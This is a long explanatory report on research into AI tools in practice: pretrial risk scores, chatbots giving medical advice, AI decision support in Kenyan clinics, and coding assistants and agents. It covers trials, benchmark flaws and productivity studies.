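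Other evidence is less favourable to judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who usually follow the recommendations release more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely do, with no difference in reoffending. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more. If both kinds of judge see similar defendants, many decisions to jail someone against the recommendation did not measurably reduce reoffending. In New York, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because 20% is a minimum, some of the remaining judges may make such mistakes too.

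None of these tests can show whether a judge was right to spare a young offender who was likely to offend again, because the judge may have predicted the risk accurately. Courts could separate disagreements about risk from disagreements about the purpose of sentencing by asking judges to record a reason for each override. If a judge writes that a defendant has a steady job and will appear in court, researchers can check whether such defendants do. A better score won't resolve the disagreement when a judge writes that a defendant is 19 and deserves another chance, because that reason is about what sentences are for.

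## Language models advising patients and clinicians

A chatbot's medical advice depends on what its user types, unlike a court's risk score, which comes from a fixed list of facts. Someone with a worrying symptom may not know which details matter. The large language models behind chatbots now do very well in medical licensing exams. In a large British experiment, three such models nearly always named the right condition when researchers tested them alone, but most people who used them failed to name it.

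### The Oxford experiment

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Others involve bloody diarrhoea and chest pain during pregnancy (heise online, *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*).

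Chance decided whether a participant used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or belonged to a control group that could use anything else, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
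| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

The two columns show different problems. The models alone were good at naming the condition, but accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points when people used them. The models alone were much worse at choosing a course of action. Even if every user had passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten would have made the wrong choice. Testing the models alone could reveal this second problem, but not the drop in accuracy when people used them.

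### How users and models misunderstood each other

When Bean and colleagues tested a model alone, they gave it everything the doctors had written, whereas participants had to decide which parts to pass on. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. They say that users often didn't know what information the model needed.

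The models themselves sometimes gave misleading information, and small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. According to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), some people misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's guidance.

Moderate losses at two steps can produce a result this poor. Suppose 60 of 100 users mention the decisive symptoms, the model names the right condition for 95% of those 60, and 60% of the users who see the right answer accept it. Only 34 of the 100 then end up with the right answer. These shares are invented, and 30 conversations are too few to estimate the real ones. Developers need to know where the losses occur, because a model that asks better questions would help with missing symptoms, while one that gives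 a single clear recommendation would help users who can't choose between several.

The participants were also acting. Someone with a severe headache can say more about it than someone who has only read a paragraph about one, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. But pain and fear can also make it harder for people to explain themselves. The experiment is good evidence that the models' scores when tested alone don't carry over to people using them, but its exact percentages may not apply to people who are ill.

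### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict this

An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but in a clinic someone has to gather them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study that shows how much diagnosis depends on this. For 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched their final one. A model that does well in exams has therefore not been tested on much of a doctor's work.

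Developers can test conversations cheaply by having another language model play the patient. The Oxford researchers found that such simulations also failed to predict how well people would do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests a reason. It compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. If simulated patients behave the same way, they will volunteer many of the symptoms that real people leave out.

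Simulated patients also resemble each other too closely. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models that played psychiatric patients filling in questionnaires. Their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real patient may have two symptoms severely and the others not at all. Larger models and different prompts didn't solve the problem, though basing the simulated patients on real symptom profiles reduced it. A chatbot that does well with such similar simulated patients may still fail real patients with unusual symptoms.

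### Are newer models better?

Much more capable models have replaced GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with 2026 models and real users. A registered trial listed by Syfrah compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, but has no published results yet. The evidence on newer models comes from written cases and simulated patients.

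Hua and colleagues cite a test of how well ChatGPT Health judges the urgency of a patient's condition. The chatbot rated more than half of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on the same 60 case descriptions in several formats. Overall accuracy ranged only from 79% to 84%, but the share of emergencies rated too low ranged from 17% to 50%, although only four of the descriptions were clear emergencies. A chatbot's measured safety can therefore depend heavily on whether the test presents a case as a form or as an ordinary message.

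Newer models also tend to give advice before they have enough information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they often failed to ask for clarification they needed. Instead, they told patients whose cases were still unclear to seek non-urgent care.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted conversations that each began with a vague message. In one, the patient writes that they are throwing up and wonders if it is food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. All three models replied to the opening message with home care advice and did not ask about long-term illnesses or medication, so a patient who stopped reading there might not have sought urgent care.

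In 9 of 12 cases across the four conversations, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This fell to 0 of 12 when the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. The instruction improved the choice of questions less reliably. Only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medication in its first reply.

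The models did better when a patient's first message was about chest pain. All three began with emergency warnings, probably because chest pain sounds dangerous. The problem was worst when the patient had already suggested a harmless explanation.

Four scripts, each run once per model and condition, are too few to show how often this happens. Early advice can also be harmless, such as taking small sips of water. Still, the tests suggest that newer models leave users to work out for themselves what information the model needs, which many participants in the Oxford experiment failed to do. Another randomised experiment would be needed to show whether a better instruction would improve real people's decisions.

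### Doctors using GPT-4

Doctors should get more out of a language model than patients do, because they know which facts matter and can judge its suggestions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this with 50 American doctors in late 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

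The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Every surviving transcript shows that the doctors used the tool, but they may have prompted it less effectively than the researchers, who had refined their own prompt over several rounds. Only 8 of the 50 doctors used a language model every week. The doctors may also have stuck to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

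The scoring may account for some of the gap. Doctors earned points for each finding they wrote down for or against a diagnosis. A model can list every finding in seconds, whereas a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out those that seem obvious. GPT-4's 92% therefore probably reflects how thoroughly it listed findings as well as its ability to diagnose.

The same group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a better result. In it, 92 doctors managed five cases, choosing tests and treatments as new information arrived. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the doctors who used it did about as well as the model.

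Doctors who used the language model also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. They scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it. Adjusting for answer length reduced the difference to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant. Wrong answers lost no points, so a doctor could raise her score by adding every suggestion that looked reasonable. The researchers checked separately for dangerous answers and found little difference between the groups.

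The results may differ because doctors often have to give up their own diagnosis to accept a new one, but can add a test or a precaution to their plan without dropping anything. This is only a guess, and the results may differ less than they seem to. The confidence interval in the diagnosis trial reaches 8 points, so that trial could have missed a benefit as large as the one found in the management trial, although the two scoring systems are not directly comparable.

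GPT-4 is now very old, and these trials used written cases, but later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence that language models improve clinicians' diagnoses in realistic settings as "limited and mixed", even though advanced models match or beat doctors in nephrology exams.

### Getting Kenyan clinicians to heed the alerts

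Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda added a language model tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians had to click a button to get its feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians don't have to ask for its advice. The new version checks the patient record whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda chose GPT-4o because it was fast, and adjusted the thresholds to limit alert fatigue.

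Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the tool's output. It ran the tool silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

At first the alerts made almost no difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda checked the alerts and found that most were good. But heavy use had slowed the software, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, so advice on the prescription came too late.

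A baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month, after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician may never have seen them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

Penda rewrote the code so that responses took under three seconds on average. Penda also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit and appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues. It told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

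The reduction in errors grew too:

| Errors in | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

Only the later reductions were statistically significant. Penda introduced the changes everywhere at once, so it is impossible to separate the effect of coaching from the effects of faster software or practice. But the model was the same throughout, and clinicians gained little from it until Penda changed how they worked with it.

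The errors are an imperfect surrogate outcome. Doctors judged the care from the visit records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

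Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

### A trial that measured treatment failure

A randomised trial of patient outcomes began at Penda's clinics four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They defined treatment failure as a patient coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

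Agweyu and colleagues call the tool in the earlier study "almost identical" to theirs. Both studies used version 2 of AI Consult with GPT-4o. The main difference was that clinicians in the trial got no incentives to use it. Many clinicians probably took part in both studies, so some of those working without the tool in the trial may already have used it for weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the alerts and triggered fewer of them over time. If that learning lasted, it would have made the trial's two groups more alike.

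The improvement announced in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (June 2026) was mainly in how experts judged the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the records could have improved more than the care did.

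Measures of the care patients received changed little. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of at-risk adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, though, which was more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

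Clinicians also did not act on much of the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts considered only 28% of these responses justified.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, so the adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

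### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The likely cause is that the two groups of clinicians saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. At Zimmerman, the clinic with the most patients in the trial, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group that saw more of its patients there can have more failures overall even if the tool helps.

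An invented example with two clinics shows how this works. In both, the tool prevents a quarter of failures:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 3,200 (1%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 64 of 1,600 (4%) | 96 of 3,200 (3%) |
| Total | 96 of 4,800 (2.0%) | 108 of 4,800 (2.25%) |

The tool helps at each clinic but seems to do harm overall, because two-thirds of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where failures are common. The trial's adjusted analysis accounts for the clinic and the clinician, so it mostly avoids this problem.

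Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but they report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this account. However, those estimates come from a statistical model that pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so they are not 14 independent successes. Differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed to the reversal.

The adjusted figure is a better measure of the tool's effect because it accounts for where the users worked. But it doesn't establish a benefit either, because its confidence interval includes 1 and corresponds to anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

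### Why a benefit is hard to detect

About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so it had few failures to prevent. If it prevents 23% of them, as the adjusted odds ratio suggests, that would be about 22 failures among the patients in the trial. But even if the tool did nothing, chance would typically make two groups of this size differ by about 14 failures, and differences between clinicians would add to that.

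The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as took part. This estimate uses the standard sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians.

Halving treatment failures was an optimistic target given the earlier study. Its figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, so most errors can't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. The tool reduced these errors by 13%. If all failures came from such errors, and the ones it prevented were no more dangerous than the rest, failures would also fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that. The tool could prevent more failures if clinicians act on its red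 alerts and thereby avoid the most dangerous errors.

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more to patients than return visits but are even rarer, with 14 among patients treated with the tool and 17 among the others. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would also take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Two weeks of follow-up can also miss a benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. Without the tool, she says, "That child would have just gone home." A child sent home with an undetected heart defect might have seemed well for the next 14 days, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success.

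## Coding assistants and coding agents

The benefits of AI are easier to measure in programming than in Penda's clinics. Researchers can time every task, so they can detect a moderate effect with a few hundred tasks.

Coding assistants suggest or write code while a programmer works. Coding agents take on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and can search a project, edit its files and run its tests with little supervision. In early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use the best tools of the time, though they believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved so much since then that it now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. How much this adds to the software people use is less clear.

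### METR's trial in early 2025

Earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programming tasks by 21% to 56%, but researchers had set the tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and the model had probably seen many similar ones in its training data. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on programmers' own work instead. The study came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

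The trial involved 16 developers of open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

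The developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This matters because AI can inflate the usual measures of output. A programmer using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| | Change in time with AI |
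|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers' own estimate implies about 80.

They could usually tell a long task from a short one, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But a developer who has just used AI never sees how long the same task would have taken by hand. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

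### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence on the other ten was inconclusive.

Several likely causes of the slowdown relate to the projects. The developers knew their code so well that they had little to learn from AI, and it slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. They also said that AI performed worse on large, complex projects and missed things that experienced contributors know but have never written down.

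The AI was unreliable too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI. But they spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, on top of the time spent writing prompts.

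Over-optimism helps explain why the developers kept using AI. A developer who realised that AI would slow down a task could have done it by hand.

The developers mostly used the best models available, so outdated models do not explain the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor does not explain it either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. Lack of practice is harder to rule out because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. However, those developers slowed down by a similar amount to the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with the tool.

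The developers might also have done more thorough work with AI, since they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less, so the extra work probably doesn't account for the lost time.

The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons between smaller groups of tasks can only be suggestive. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings. They say AI may well have greatly sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, even at the time of the study.

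### Why a second trial could not settle the matter

From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers had started using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
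| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates point to time savings, though neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

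An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and cuts the other 30 to half an hour each, which reduces her total from 200 hours to 155, a saving of about 22%. If she keeps 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining 80 tasks take 160 hours by hand and 145 with AI, so the measured saving is about 9%.

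Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people who would have worked without AI at the higher rate. The work had also become harder to time, because developers often do something else while an agent runs.

METR concludes that the true savings were probably larger than the estimates, and that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025. Only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the data, which limits the error, but the missing developers were probably the most enthusiastic users. The problem will grow as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. Asking developers how much time they save is not a reliable alternative, because in the first trial they were wrong even about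 whether AI had saved them time.

### What SWE-bench Verified measures

The models of early 2025 looked much better in tests. According to METR, the best of them could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. This benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if it succeeds on automated tests of the new behaviour and on older tests for the rest of the project.

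In one bug from METR's first trial, a function for splitting text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. A test can run the function on that phrase and compare the result with the correct one. If they match, the test passes, whether the programmer fixed the rule in two clear lines or added fifty that nobody else can follow.

In an open-source project, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to add it to the project, or "merge" it. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

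The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For instance, a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Merge rates were 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores without this adjustment and about 24 points below with it. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

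Some patches were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not solve the original problem even though they passed the tests. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 did much worse than the Claude models.

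Rejections over small flaws don't explain the gap, although there may have been many of them. When METR also counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models' scores were still only about half as high as on the benchmark.

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems with style. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the human patches, but METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers part of a single benchmark and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have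 changed.

### Flaws in the benchmarks' own tests

A correct patch can also fail a benchmark's tests. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) summarises OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one leading model could not reliably solve. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. The tasks and their solutions are also public, so models may have seen the answers during training.

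OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer gave useful information and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too. Experienced software engineers judged 249 of them (34%) to be broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 (27%), according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

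Some of the flaws make models look worse than they are. A test may require details that the task description omits or contradicts, so correct code fails. Other tests check too little and let incomplete code pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

A model with a pass rate of 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have written incomplete code that passed a weak test, or guessed or remembered details missing from the task description. The score could therefore be higher or lower than the share of tasks the model really solved.

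### How one faster stage limits the total gain

Writing code that a maintainer would accept is only part of producing software. Suppose a new feature takes a team ten hours: four to write the code, three to review it, and three to decide what to build and to release it. If AI makes writing the code five times as fast, that step takes 48 minutes and the whole feature takes 6.8 hours, so the team can complete 47% more features in the same time. If writing the code took no time, each feature would still take six hours, and the team would complete 67% more.

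The gain shrinks if AI makes more work for others. If the reviewers need an extra hour because there is more code to read, the feature takes 7.8 hours, and the team completes only 28% more.

This calculation assumes that every feature needs the same mix of work. In a study of how much AI speeds up researchers, METR (2026) uses a more general formula from economics:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

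Here U is the total gain, β is the share of time that people spent on coding before they had AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily extra code can make up for doing less of the other work. With β at 0.4, as in the example, the formula gives:

| Elasticity (σ) | Total gain if coding is 5 times as fast | Total gain if coding takes no time |
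|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47× | 1.67× |
| 0.25 | 1.55× | 1.98× |
| 2 | 2.60× | No limit |

The first row describes the team that always needs the same mix. The last might describe a researcher who can run many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tries a range.

The formula also assumes that people can move freely from coding to other work. If they can't, finished code piles up waiting for review. Similarly, when X-ray reports in England became faster, patients still waited just as long for a CT scan.

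### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

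| Measure of output | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which is close to the fixed mix in the example.

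The number of releases may understate the benefit, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and some may have started just as they got busy. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

They also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a larger share of them found hardly any users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. These data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even with few users.

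*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms using records of their programmers' work up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks the firms completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks didn't become larger either, as far as the researchers could estimate. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

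So AI may have increased these firms' output slightly, but by much less than it increased their code. The gain in code was smaller than on GitHub partly because the averages include programmers who rarely used the agents.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

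The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed at the time of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

The target does not seem to have led developers to raise their numbers without doing more useful work, for instance by splitting one change into several, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, but He et al. calculate that this accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

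AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also call the company an unusually favourable setting because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

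Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI was least helpful to people working on large, mature projects they knew well.

### Who reviews the extra code?

The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Much of the reviewing passed to AI:

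| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, no human reviewed about a third of the pull requests, and people approved many of the others without comment. After the first human review, changes written by AI took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of the same size by the same author.

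The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. Developers did not revert, or undo, a larger share of changes than before, and they did not seem to need more bug fixes after merging AI-written changes. This is reassuring about faults that people notice quickly, but it is little evidence about code that works but is hard to understand, or about security holes nobody has found yet. Programmers also learn about their colleagues' work by reviewing code, and fewer of them may now know how a given part of the product works.

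Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Even $856 is small next to a programmer's salary, so the extra code could easily be worth the cost, but you can't tell from the number of pull requests whether it was.

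### Code quality after projects adopt agents

Code can pass its tests and get through review but still make later work harder. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared 518 open-source projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar projects that had not. In the projects that adopted agents, warnings from software that looks for likely faults rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard code is for people to follow rose by about 39%.

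Projects that had not used AI before made 36% more commits after adopting coding agents. In projects that already used AI code editors, commits rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, but the code still became more complex. These projects may have ended up with code that is harder to maintain for little gain in speed. But complexity had begun to rise in some of them before they adopted agents, which suggests that the comparison projects were not a perfect match.

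How a team sets up its agents may affect the quality of the code they write. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects that had not used AI before. Complexity rose by 27% in projects with files that told the agents about the project, such as its coding standards, and by 53% in those without. Careful teams are more likely both to write such files and to keep their code simple, so the files may not have caused the difference. Still, they take little effort to write, and maintainers in METR's study often rejected patches for ignoring a project's conventions.

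*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports more favourable results from 37,623 pull requests that agents and people submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, developers had reverted 11.5% of changes by people, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the rate for people. Developers may have given Codex easier tasks, so these figures don't rank the agents by ability, but they are evidence against the idea that AI code generally breaks soon after merging.

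The two sets of findings are compatible, because a change that nobody reverts within 90 days can still make the next change harder. Both studies cover agents from 2025, and newer models may write simpler code.

### The position in late 2026

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Code per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. OpenAI estimated in its November 2026 report on research acceleration that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

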